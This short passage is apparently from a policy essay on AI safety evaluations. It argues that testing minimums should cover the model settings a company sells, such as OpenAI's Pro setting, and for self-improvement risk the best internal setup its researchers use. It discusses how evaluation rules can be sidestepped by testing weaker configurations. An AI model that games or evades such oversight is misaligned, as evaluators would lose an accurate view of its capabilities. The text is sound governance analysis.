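Tying the minimum to the settings a company sells, whether or not it publishes a score for them, would remove most of that incentive. OpenAI would have to cover Pro's setting as long as customers could buy it. This rule would still leave out systems that a company uses only internally, which matter most for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework already applies to significant internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier, so for self-improvement the minimum should be the best setup the company's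 own researchers use.
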